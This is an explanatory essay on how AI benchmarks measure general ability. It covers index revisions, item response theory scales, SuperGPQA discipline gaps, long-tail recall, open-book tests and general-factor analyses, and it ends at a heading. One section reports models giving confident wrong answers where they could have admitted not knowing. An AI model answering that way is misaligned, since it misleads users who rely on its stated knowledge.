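The Intelligence Index shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61. Version 5 of the index, released eight weeks later, dropped three benchmarks, added two and replaced or revised others. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 57, but it ranked second, and Claude Fable 5.1 was no longer in the top three. Artificial Analysis also reports that the best open-weights model, one whose developer releases it for others to run, trailed the leader by three points on the previous version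 and by 12 on the new one.

Some of the revisions involved the same kind of filtering. The new index uses 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. This makes sense for a company that wants to tell the best models apart, since problems they all solve don't help. But it also lowers the scores and prevents readers from comparing a 2026 score with one from 2024.

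### Attempts at a common scale

School examiners have long had to compare scores from exams with different questions. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, has new questions every year, but scores from different years are meant to be comparable. One statistical method for such comparisons is item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Examiners can use it to compare two students who sat different exams, as long as enough other results connect those exams.

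*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* applies a similar method to AI, treating whole benchmarks as the items. The research group Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. Each benchmark also has a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

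score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and one has a difficulty of 120 and the other 150. The formula predicts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet will score 73% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one, while GPT-5 will score 95% and 50%. The same improvement in capability adds 22 points on the easier benchmark and 38 on the harder one, a difference the index can allow for.

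The index corrects much of the distortion from adversarial filtering because it can treat a filtered exam as a very difficult one. Some distortion remains because the formula gives each benchmark a single difficulty for all models, while a filtered exam is especially hard for the models used to filter it. Some of a later model's apparent gain therefore comes from not having been used in the filtering.

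Unlike raw scores, the index can be used to compare rates of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with six points a year for other models. The points have no meaning on their own, but the ratio suggests that progress with reasoning models has been more than twice as fast.

Artificial Analysis launched a similar scale, the Progress Index, which also uses item response theory so that people can compare models released years apart. The blogger datamager built another, inspired by the SAT, on which the top score rose nearly 1,900 points in three and a half years. Each scale has its own units, so that gain can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 14 points a year.

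None of these scales is completely fixed. Globaia, which publishes a chart based on Epoch AI's index, notes that older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new models and benchmarks. Globaia used the Intelligence Index until November 2026 but dropped it because version 5 included scores for only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023.

A common scale also depends on which benchmarks go into it. If nobody has built a good test of some ability, a model can lack that ability completely without scoring any lower. Epoch AI's index has no maximum score, but that doesn't help locate AGI on it. To mark a human level, researchers would have to decide which people to test and then give them enough of the same benchmarks.

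## Do gaps in niche fields show a limit of general ability or only missing facts?

DeepSeek-R1 answered 64% of SuperGPQA's science questions correctly but only 54% of its agronomy questions. Someone who accepts the diagnosis claim might conclude that the model lacks a general ability it would need in an unfamiliar field. A simpler explanation is that its training data contained too little about crops and livestock.

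### The argument from gaps

The best case for a missing ability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A general mind can carry principles from familiar fields into unfamiliar ones.
2. Those principles are enough to answer many graduate-level questions in niche fields.
3. Language models nevertheless do much worse in fields with little written material.
4. So their skill depends on how well their training text covers a field, and they lack this general ability.

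The argument doesn't require a perfect score, so it avoids the problem that no pass mark has been set. It is also plausible when applied to people. A physicist who takes up wood science has a head start, because heat and moisture move through timber according to laws the physicist already knows. If a model can state the same laws but gets no head start, it doesn't understand them the way the physicist does.

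But a low score can have other causes. Suppose an exam asks how much a board narrows as it dries from 20% moisture to 10%. The board was 200 mm wide when freshly cut and would lose 16 mm if dried completely. Wood starts to shrink only when its moisture falls below about 30%, and from there it shrinks roughly in proportion to the moisture it loses. The board therefore loses 16 × 10/30, or about 5.3 mm.

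A model could get this wrong in three ways:

- **Missing fact.** It has never learned about the 30% threshold, assumes that the board shrinks steadily from the moment it is cut, and gets an answer that is far too low.
- **Failure to transfer.** It knows the threshold and can solve the same kind of proportion for a steel rod, but doesn't apply it to a board.
- **Mismatch of sources.** It does everything right but uses a threshold of 28%, as some textbooks do, and picks 5.7 mm when the answer key has 5.3 mm.

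Only a failure to transfer supports the argument that gaps show a limit of general ability. The three kinds of failure also respond to different remedies, which makes it possible to tell them apart. More time to think might help a model apply a principle. It can't supply a threshold the model never learned, though a larger memory or an open textbook can.

### Which fields are weak

The table lists the average accuracy of the ten best models in each discipline, as reported in *SuperGPQA*, and the share of questions that require calculation or formal reasoning. The last two columns give gains in percentage points, calculated from the same paper. One shows the gain from switching OpenAI's o3-mini from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, and the other shows the gain from increasing Meta's Llama 3.1 from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model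 has learned.

| Discipline | Top-ten average (%) | Needs calculation (%) | Gain from more thinking | Gain from a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature and arts | 46.9 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Agronomy | 47.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| History | 48.3 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 16.9 |
| Education | 52.2 | 0.4 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| Management | 52.7 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Military science | 53.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
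| Engineering | 53.9 | 55.4 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Medicine | 54.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Science | 54.5 | 66.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Philosophy | 55.6 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Law | 56.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Sociology | 57.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Economics | 58.3 | 20.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The averages for broad disciplines range only from 47% to 58%, so at this level the claim that models do "much worse" in thinly covered fields looks exaggerated. Agronomy is near the bottom, as expected if thin coverage lowers scores, but literature and history are just as low, and both have plenty of written material. Models might do worse in niche fields such as wood science, but each has only about 50 questions, so the scores are too noisy to tell.

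The history results fit the argument especially poorly. Annotators rated 73% of the history questions easy and fewer than 1% hard, but rated 43% of the science questions hard. The best models still scored six points lower in history than in science.

Whether a model answers a question correctly probably depends less on how much has been written about the field than on how much has been written about the particular fact in the question. Millions of pages cover the French Revolution, but an examiner can easily ask about something that appears on only a dozen of them.

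### More thinking or more memory

ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro and o3-mini at its highest setting had almost the same total score, 55.09% and 55.22%. But Doubao led on the easy questions by 57.70% to 53.05%, and o3-mini led on the hard ones by 56.16% to 43.80%. We would expect this if hard questions mainly test reasoning and easy ones mainly test knowledge.

This comparison is partly circular because the difficulty ratings drew on how often models answered correctly. If many of those answers came from chat models, then "hard" partly means "hard for chat models", and a reasoning model would look good on hard questions even if those questions had nothing else in common. Scores by discipline don't have this problem, because a question's discipline doesn't depend on which models answer it correctly.

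In history, o3-mini scored 36.80%, compared with 53.56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52.52% for GPT-4o. Neither of those is a reasoning model, and both did far worse than o3-mini in science. OpenAI's larger reasoning model, o1, scored 60.98% in history, the highest of any model tested. It did about as well as o3-mini on the hard questions, so o3-mini probably trailed it by 24 points in history because it knew fewer historical facts, not because it reasoned less well.

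*SuperGPQA* offers a different explanation for the wide spread in history scores, suggesting that the humanities demand context-dependent reasoning, cultural interpretation and ethical judgement. That might be true of history essays, but it fits multiple-choice questions poorly, especially when annotators rated most of the history questions easy and GPT-4o, which is weak on hard questions, did well on them.

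The reasoning settings of o3-mini provide a cleaner test, because the same model should have the same facts available at every setting. Raising the setting from lowest to highest added 12.6 points on hard questions but only 4.3 on easy ones. In literature, agronomy and history, the three weakest disciplines, it added between three and four points. If models had the facts in these disciplines but hadn't worked out how to apply them, more reasoning should have produced larger gains.

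Education and management are exceptions to the pattern. Their scores rose almost eight points with more thinking, though hardly any of their questions involve calculation. Perhaps more thinking helps a model rule out implausible options in those subjects, or perhaps their questions depend more on principles than agronomy questions do.

The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 17 points higher in history than the 70-billion version, a larger gain than in any other discipline. This fits the idea that a bigger model can store more facts, but training evidently also affects how much of a model's knowledge shows up on an exam, which weakens this evidence. Llama 3.3, a later model with 70 billion parameters, achieved half of that gain with no increase in size. Before Meta trained the two Llama 3.1 models to follow instructions, they were only about one point apart in history.

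Occasional slips explain few of Doubao's errors. The team had it answer every question 32 times and took the most common answer, which should correct such slips, but the score stayed between about 55% and 57%.

### Textbooks and language

Doubao, a Chinese model, beat GPT-4o by 8.7 points on SuperGPQA's agronomy questions, less than its 10.7-point lead on the whole exam. Many of SuperGPQA's references were translated from Chinese, so a Western model might lose points in agronomy because it learned different terms or conventions. But if that were the main reason for low agronomy scores, Chinese models should have an unusually large lead there.

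The team also checked whether models failed because they couldn't tell which field a question came from, by retesting Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with the subfield named in the instructions. The largest model's score rose from 40.82% to 41.93%, and the smallest model's fell slightly. Ambiguity about the field therefore seems to lower a good model's score by about one point. The test doesn't rule out mismatches within a field, as in the board example, where two textbooks use different numbers. How common those are can't be determined from the published scores.

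### How models learn rare facts

The best evidence that coverage matters comes from older models whose training text was public. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in a large trivia set. A document counted as relevant to a question about Dante's birthplace if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. This method was rough. In a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

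Accuracy was still strongly related to the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. On the questions with the most relevant documents, it was also more than four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. There was little difference on questions that had few, because the first model had also done badly on them.

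When models could read the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, their disadvantage on rare facts disappeared, and they did slightly better on these questions than on common ones. People who could see the source text showed the same trend. So the rare questions weren't harder to understand, and the models could use the facts once they had them.

The result shows how a model can have a large gap in a niche field without lacking any special ability for that field. But the questions were one-line trivia, so it doesn't show that a model can apply principles learned elsewhere to wood science. Such a gap may also be hard to fill by collecting more of the same kind of text. Kandpal and colleagues found that five training datasets tended to cover the same facts well and the same facts poorly.

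"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" estimates, by extrapolating from the BLOOM models, that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on rare facts. That is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. Developers have since found more efficient ways to improve models.

### Recall in 2025 and 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its six broad domains, including law, health and business, together account for 44% of US wages. Models answer without search or documents. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and a model that doesn't remember it has no obvious way to work it out.

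GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in November 2025, at 39%. The figure is low partly because the team tested draft questions on leading models to make sure they were difficult enough. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be more accurate.

Jackson and colleagues also compared the results with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which at the time included several tests of reasoning and programming. Some models that scored well on the index did badly on factual reliability, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did unusually well. The most reliable model was Claude 4.1 Opus in law, software engineering and the humanities, Grok 4 in health and science, and GPT-5.1 in business. These rankings use a score that subtracts wrong answers, so they reflect caution as well as knowledge.

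Accuracy has risen quickly since then, so the gaps of 2025 were not a fixed limit on what language models could recall. Artificial Analysis later reported 57% for GPT-5.5, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 68% for Claude Fable 5.1 in autumn 2026. The latest version has a somewhat different set of questions, but most models' net scores fell with the change because it removed questions that had become too easy.

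Recall still seems to lag behind reasoning on HLE-Diamond, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both did much worse on the knowledge questions than on the reasoning questions. But nobody has shown that the two halves are equally difficult by any outside standard, so the size of the difference means little.

### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

A missing fact explains why a model can't answer a question, but it doesn't explain why the model answers anyway. SuperGPQA can't separate the two, because a guess costs nothing and may earn a point. AA-Omniscience tells models to say so if they don't know, and its main score penalizes errors:

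score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it leaves unanswered or answers only partly. In 2025 it was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% incorrectly, which gives a net score of about −10. Grok 4 was equally accurate but gave fewer wrong answers, so its net score was about zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of only 36%.

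Giving a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance is much stronger evidence of a general weakness than not knowing about coal coke. A good chemist who is asked about medieval law will usually admit to not knowing, and that habit is useful in every field. Frameworks from Google DeepMind and others treat a system's grasp of its own knowledge as part of general intelligence. A model's results in a niche field can therefore reveal a general weakness through the wrong answers it gives when it could have declined to answer, but not through its accuracy.

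The weakness also turned out to be fixable. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score, 54. A model could get a very low hallucination rate by refusing to answer anything, but a net score of 54 requires it to answer more than half the questions correctly.

### What search adds

If a model fails only because it lacks facts, it should do much better when given them. An open-book test can therefore separate missing facts from a failure to transfer principles. *SuperGPQA* includes only closed-book tests, so the evidence has to come from other benchmarks.

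On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Mythos Preview with tools gained only 18% of the points it had missed without them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 gained 30%. Zoom lists GPT-5 at 35.2% with tools, about ten points above the exam organisers' figure without tools.

This is only weak evidence that most errors had nothing to do with missing facts, because the exam is a poor test of how much search helps. Its questions are meant to resist search, and as Epoch AI notes, a quick look online shouldn't be enough to answer them. The gains also don't come from search alone. According to the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Mythos Preview could run code, which helps with calculations whether or not the model has looked anything up. LLM Reference notes that DeepSeek doesn't specify its tools.

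Search seems to help much more with ordinary factual questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports closed-book scores of 30.6% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 55.8% for GPT-5 and 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. With search, they scored 73.2%, 77.7% and 83.8%, and the gap between the best and worst fell from 46 points to 11. The two tests use different questions, so the scores don't show exactly how much search helped. But if a model's low closed-book score reflected some deep inability, it probably wouldn't do so well with search.

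Stored knowledge is still useful to a model that can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to recognise an abbreviation or technical term before it can search for the right thing. For example, someone who has never heard of the threshold at which wood starts to shrink may not realise there is anything to look up.

### Learning from a supplied text

Some tests give the model all the information it needs, so it doesn't have to search for it. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 background texts and 1,899 tasks based on them, all written by experts. One text sets out the entire legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Other texts alter real facts or draw on very recent or specialised material, such as new product manuals.

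Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so prior knowledge barely helped. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, and giving it more time to think had added only 2.5 points.

These failures support the argument from gaps most directly, because missing facts can't explain them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 of the benchmark's requirements and traced 95.5% of them to the task or the supplied text. Only 0.4% could not be derived from either, and the rest were snippets too short to judge. The paper also tested twelve existing methods for helping models use such texts, and they gave limited gains over supplying the whole text.

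A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement, and the average task has 16.6 of them. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would solve about a quarter of the tasks, which is close to GPT-5.1's score of 24%. Real errors cluster, so we can't conclude that GPT-5.1 met 92% of the requirements, but its score is compatible with having learned most of the material.

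Some of the failures also have little to do with understanding a new subject. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke a formatting rule. Content problems were more common. The model overlooked information in the text in 55% of its failures and misused information from the text in 62% (many answers had more than one problem).

In one task, Gemini 3 Pro received the manual for a fictional drone delivery system and a request to arrange an urgent delivery of hazardous material with a command that would bypass the safety checks. The model correctly identified that no such command existed, but the workflow it wrote instead left out the required request for airspace clearance and the drone's number and destination. The response met two of the four requirements. A new employee who had read the manual might make the same mistakes on the first day, but probably not after a supervisor pointed them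 out.

Models did worst on tasks that required them to discover patterns in data or reason about a simulated environment, solving 11.8% on average. In the other categories, the text mostly states the rules and the model has to apply them. The argument from gaps is more about finding rules than applying them, and models were worse at finding them.

Dou and colleagues conclude that models have only a nascent ability to learn from new material. That fairly described the 2025 models they tested, but it may not apply to models from late 2026. GPT-6 Astra has since scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. It can clearly find some rules for itself, though puzzles differ from legal codes and drone manuals. Dou and colleagues' main results also include no human scores, so it is unclear how many people would meet every requirement after reading a text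 once.

### Nobody masters 285 disciplines

An obvious objection to the whole argument is that no person could pass SuperGPQA either. On GPQA, skilled non-specialists with web access and over half an hour per question scored 34%, compared with 65% for specialists. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. After the standard correction for guessing, specialists knew about 53% of the answers and non-specialists about 12%.

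These outsiders had general intelligence by any definition, and many of them presumably knew much of the neighbouring science. They still couldn't apply enough of it to answer graduate-level questions in an unfamiliar field. This is strong evidence against the premise that general principles are enough, at least within half an hour. It also means a model that scores 54% in agronomy probably knows far more about the subject than most professors.

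Defenders of the argument can reply that a person could learn any one of the 285 disciplines. A chemist who knows nothing about textile engineering could take a degree in it, so the chemist's ignorance reflects a choice about how to spend a few years. On this view, a system should be judged by how well it can learn a new field rather than by what it already knows.

That is a good reply, but it means the exam can no longer serve as evidence of general ability. A closed-book score measures what a model has learned, not how easily it could learn something else. The chemist would fail the textile exam today but might pass it in four years, and today's score would poorly predict the later one.

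The reply also raises a question about how models learn. During training, BLOOM needed thousands of relevant documents to become fairly reliable on a fact that a person might remember after reading it a few times. The models Kandpal and colleagues tested could use a rare fact at once when given the right paragraph. But a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model won't have the fact in the next conversation unless someone supplies it again. A student does something in between, reading a few textbooks over several years and retaining much of what is in them.

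A developer could close most of a gap in textile engineering by training the model on more material from that field. That would be real progress under OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, because a mill owner has little reason to care how the model learned the work, but it would be almost no evidence of progress under Chollet's, because the gain would come from the developer's preparation rather than the model's own ability to learn.

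## Do scores in different fields reflect one general ability?

Models that do well in one field mostly do well in the others too. If developers always worked on one subject at a time, a model's result in one field would be a poor guide to its results elsewhere, because training on textile engineering alone should raise its score in that subfield and leave its score in law roughly where it was. One explanation for the shared pattern is that a single general ability lies behind all the scores, which would make a rising exam score better evidence of progress toward AGI. But scores can rise and fall together for other reasons, which psychologists have debated for more than a century.

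### The general factor in human tests

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test also tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, and that this factor predicts job performance, education and health.

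This general factor is a statistical summary, and researchers disagree about what produces it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores on two tests correlate because the tests share some of them. A more recent theory is that improving one ability makes it easier to improve others. For example, a child who reads well learns more facts, which make further reading easier. If either theory is right, the general factor exists in the scores but doesn't correspond to anything in the brain.

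### Finding the factor in a table of scores

Correlation is the usual measure of how closely two sets of scores go together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Principal component analysis summarises the correlations among many tests at once.

Suppose a table has a row for each model and a column for each of five tests. We first standardise each test by rescaling its scores to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so the five tests have a total variance of 5. We then find the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The variance of that sum is the first eigenvalue. It would be 1 if the tests were unrelated and 5 if each model had the same standardised score on all five tests.

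Krakauer extracted a general factor from the scores of 19 models on five tests: MMLU, GPQA Diamond (a difficult subset of GPQA), the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and the programming test HumanEval. The first eigenvalue was 4.50, so the general factor accounted for 4.50 / 5, or 90%, of the variance. The five tests had almost equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46, so the factor is practically the same as a model's average standardised score.

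The 90% figure describes only the differences between the models, not how capable they are. Nineteen weak models could produce the same figure if the best of them was best at everything. The ADeLe Team, who favour a different method, also point out that an ability can't show up as a factor if every model has it or every model lacks it. So a group of models can show "general intelligence" in Spearman's sense while being far from AGI in any other sense.

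### A larger sample

Nineteen models is a small sample, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger one. It started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. It compared these on 12 tests, nine of them assembled from MMLU questions. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in an analysis that also allowed for smaller factors.

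The researchers had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. They found just one smaller factor, which combined reading and knowledge.

Models' scores on three sets of MMLU questions, one on law, ethics and philosophy, one on health and one on miscellaneous subjects, had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. When scores correlate this strongly, adding more subjects of the same kind will hardly change how models rank. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of 51 and 41 questions, both from MMLU's elementary mathematics section. These presumably test much the same thing, so the low figure probably reflects noise from having so few questions. SuperGPQA's smallest subfields have about as few.

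Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure it should be called intelligence. Their tests were nearly all verbal or mathematical, and models may do well on them because of what they have already learned. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded the factor reflects achievement rather than intelligence, but they explicitly left the question open.

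### Did reasoning models weaken the factor?

Krakauer also divided models by release date and repeated the analysis for each period, using four of the five tests (all but GPQA Diamond).

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the general factor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79 |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92 |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64 |

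Krakauer suggests that a second dimension emerged in the last period, which begins with the arrival of reasoning models. These models scored higher than others on difficult mathematics and science, but not on tests that depend more on recall. o3-mini showed a similar pattern on SuperGPQA.

However, the 64% comes from only four models. To see how large a factor could arise by chance, Krakauer shuffled the scores within each test 10,000 times. With seven models and four tests, 5% of the shuffled results were 64% or higher. Four models would reach that level by chance even more often, so the figure can't show that a general factor existed in this period, much less how strong it was. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test and calls the second dimension suggestive.

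The fall from the second period to the third is better supported. With all five tests and seven models in each period, the factor's share dropped from 92% to 77%, and both figures are far above what shuffling produces. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers choosing different designs and specialities. Another possible cause is that some tests were close to saturation. The remaining differences between models would then be mostly noise, and correlations would fall even if the models hadn't become more specialised.

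After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative. Most of this is a result of the arithmetic, though he reads it as a trade-off in which models gain one capability at the expense of another. If we mark a student's five grades relative to the student's own average, the grades above it have to balance the ones below it. With five tests, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even without any trade-off, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The individual correlations are more informative. MATH still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which suggests that difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate.

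### Correlations between SuperGPQA's disciplines

*SuperGPQA* charts the correlations between scores in its 13 disciplines. The table gives three of them, calculated from the paper's scores. The middle column covers all 38 entries for reasoning and chat models, some of which are versions or settings of the same model. The last column covers only the 20 entries that scored at least 40% overall.

| Disciplines | All 38 | Best 20 |
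|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| History and literature | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Science and history | 0.75 | 0.10 |

A single general ability looks plausible when models of all levels are compared, because a model with half a billion parameters scores badly in every discipline and DeepSeek-R1 does fairly well in all of them. But among the better models, science scores barely predict history scores, although scores in closely related disciplines are still strongly correlated.

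Correlations usually shrink across a narrower range of models. A standard formula predicts that this alone would have lowered the correlation between science and history from 0.75 to about 0.5. Most of the further drop to 0.10 comes from two small OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, which account for four of the 20 entries. Without them, the correlation is about 0.4. The 0.10 figure therefore shouldn't be generalized to all language models, but it does show how easily a general factor can weaken when a developer builds a model that is good at reasoning but has limited knowledge.

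### How much do 285 fields add?

Strong correlations make breadth less useful than it appears. If we average *n* independent standardised scores, the average has a variance of 1/*n*. If we average *k* scores that all have a correlation of *r* with one another, the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent scores that the *k* correlated ones are worth:

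effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If scores on every pair of SuperGPQA's 285 subfields had a correlation of 0.8, the subfields would be equivalent to 285 / (1 + 284 × 0.8), or about 1.25, independent subjects. Adding more subfields could not raise this above 1/0.8, or 1.25.

The 0.8 is an assumption, so the table also shows results for other correlations. The last column gives the correlation between a model's average on five subfields and its average on all 285, ignoring the noise from having few questions in each.

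| Correlation between fields | Effective number, 5 fields | Effective number, 285 fields | Correlation of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 9.69 | 0.61 |

If the true correlation between subfields is near 0.8, questions from five subfields would be enough to rank models in nearly the same order. At 0.1, the ranking would depend heavily on the other 280. The real correlations vary, and the split between science and history suggests that a good sample of five should include both kinds of subject.

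Testing many fields can reveal exceptions even when it barely changes the ranking. At its highest setting, o3-mini came third of the 38 entries in science but 17th in history, which an exam covering only science and engineering would have missed. Exceptions matter most for the necessity claim, because if an AGI must be competent in every field, one very weak field rules a model out, however well its average predicts its scores in the others.

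### Why do scores rise together?

The simplest explanation for the correlations is that later models tend to be better at everything. A table that mixes models from 2023 and 2025 will therefore show strong correlations even if developers improved each skill separately. Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five tests. When he fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains part of the factor but not most of it. Ilić and Gignac's results support this, since the factor was still strong even though half of their models were less than five months old.

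Models of the same age still differ in size and cost. A company that spends ten times as much on a model will probably get better results in both chemistry and law, even if the two subjects have nothing in common. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Larger models may have more of some shared ability, or they may have more room for separate facts and skills, and this result fits both explanations equally well.

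Shared training data could also produce a general factor. *SuperGPQA* provides some direct evidence of overlap, since models from both OpenAI and Google appeared to have learned the same mistakes from exercise websites. But material that every model has learned equally well can't explain why one model scores higher than another. For this explanation to work, some models must absorb more of the common material than others, or learn from more of it. That seems likely, given that larger BLOOM models recalled more from the same text.

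On SuperGPQA, o3-mini gained more in science than in history from extra thinking, while Llama 3.1 gained more in history from extra size. If one shared mechanism were responsible for performance in every field, each of these changes should have improved scores in both fields by a similar amount. The general factor may have been so strong in 2023 partly because, as Krakauer notes, all the leading laboratories were taking the same approach of building larger models and using more data. If so, the factor partly reflects how the industry was building models rather than a property of artificial intelligence.

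### Does the cause matter?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that we can do without a hidden trait called intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

generality = average of *f*(*t*), with each task *t* weighted by how likely it is to come up

Here, *f*(*t*) is how well the model performs task *t*. In the accompanying example, three engineers each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who optimises for all three sports succeeds without assuming that athletic intelligence exists. The example shows that someone can aim for broad competence without believing in a general ability, but it isn't evidence against the existence of general abilities.

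On this definition, an exam average can measure generality whatever causes the correlations, though somebody still has to choose the weights, as with SuperGPQA's four averages. Drawing conclusions about tasks that aren't on the exam is a more serious difficulty. Dhar and colleagues appeal to a mathematical result that learning many tasks gives better guarantees about new ones, but it assumes that the new tasks come from the same range as the old. Inferring from a model's SuperGPQA score that it can learn an unfamiliar job requires a reason to think that both depend on the same ability, so the cause of the correlations matters again.

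### Rating the questions instead

Another approach is to identify what each question requires before looking at models' scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales that run from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Eleven describe abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five describe kinds of knowledge. The other two describe how unusual a question is and how long it takes. For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

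GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the 18 scales. Five people rated a sample of the same questions and agreed on consensus ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. This shows that the model applies the scales as people do, but not that the scales are the right ones.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that don't demand a higher level of any other ability. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an accuracy of 62% on the same questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Ability scores therefore avoid much of the problem that arises when organisers filter exams to make them harder. They also don't change when someone adds new models to the comparison,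 whereas a general factor can. The ADeLe Team, who are promoting this method, note that earlier analyses found one, two or three factors depending on which models and tests they included.

The 15 models differed both in overall ability and in specific abilities. The oldest were weak on every scale and the newest were generally strong, but those in between had different strengths and weaknesses. Knowledge depended mainly on model size. Reasoning models did better on the logical and quantitative scales, as expected. They were also better at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though the result for other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

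A predictor that uses the ratings can also estimate whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, both from types of task the predictor hasn't seen, it gives the first a higher chance of success about 81% of the time. For entirely new benchmarks, the figure is 75%. Using only the model's average score would give 50%, because the average is the same for both questions. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set. Even if six scales are enough to forecast most exam results, that is more than a single general ability would require.

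### What popular tests measure

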